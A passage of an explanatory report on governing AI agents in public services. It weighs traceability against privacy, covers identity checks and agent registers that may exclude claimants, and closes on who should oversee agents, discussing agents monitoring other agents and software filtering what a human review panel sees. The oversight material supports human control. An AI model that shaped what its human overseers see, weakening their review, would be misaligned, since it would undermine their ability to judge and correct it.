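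Traceability conflicts with privacy. The file that shows why the software flagged the woman also contains her new address, which her former partner may be looking for. McMullen suggests that systems check a proof of one fact, such as that she lives in the district, without copying the underlying record. This protects her, but an investigator would have less evidence when the software is wrong. Deleting logs quickly creates a similar problem, since people who challenge a debt years later may need them. Malcolm (2026), of Britain's data protection regulator, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that agents' changing access to data may create security risks. The regulator plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

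Too little identification also causes problems. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. Nationality checks would have allowed it to suspend only foreign nationals, but every user would first have had to prove their nationality.

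Registration can also exclude people. Eichholtzer recommends that public services accept only agents they can verify and keep a register of trusted ones. A claimant's application could then be blocked because her cheap or unfamiliar agent isn't on the register. So the World Bank also wants a non-digital route for anyone who can't or doesn't want to use an agent.

The hardest conflict is over who should watch the agents. IMDA suggests using some agents to monitor others, because people can't keep up with every action. Almeida and colleagues argue that each extra layer of software leaves less room for human judgement. The redesigned office would need software to search 20,000 files a month for patterns and people to decide whether a pattern is unfair. But if software chooses which patterns the panel sees, the panel is in the same position as a caseworker with a sorted queue. The office could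 let panel members pull files at random and question the caseworkers who handled them. At half an hour a file, ten members could read 60 between them in a three-hour meeting.
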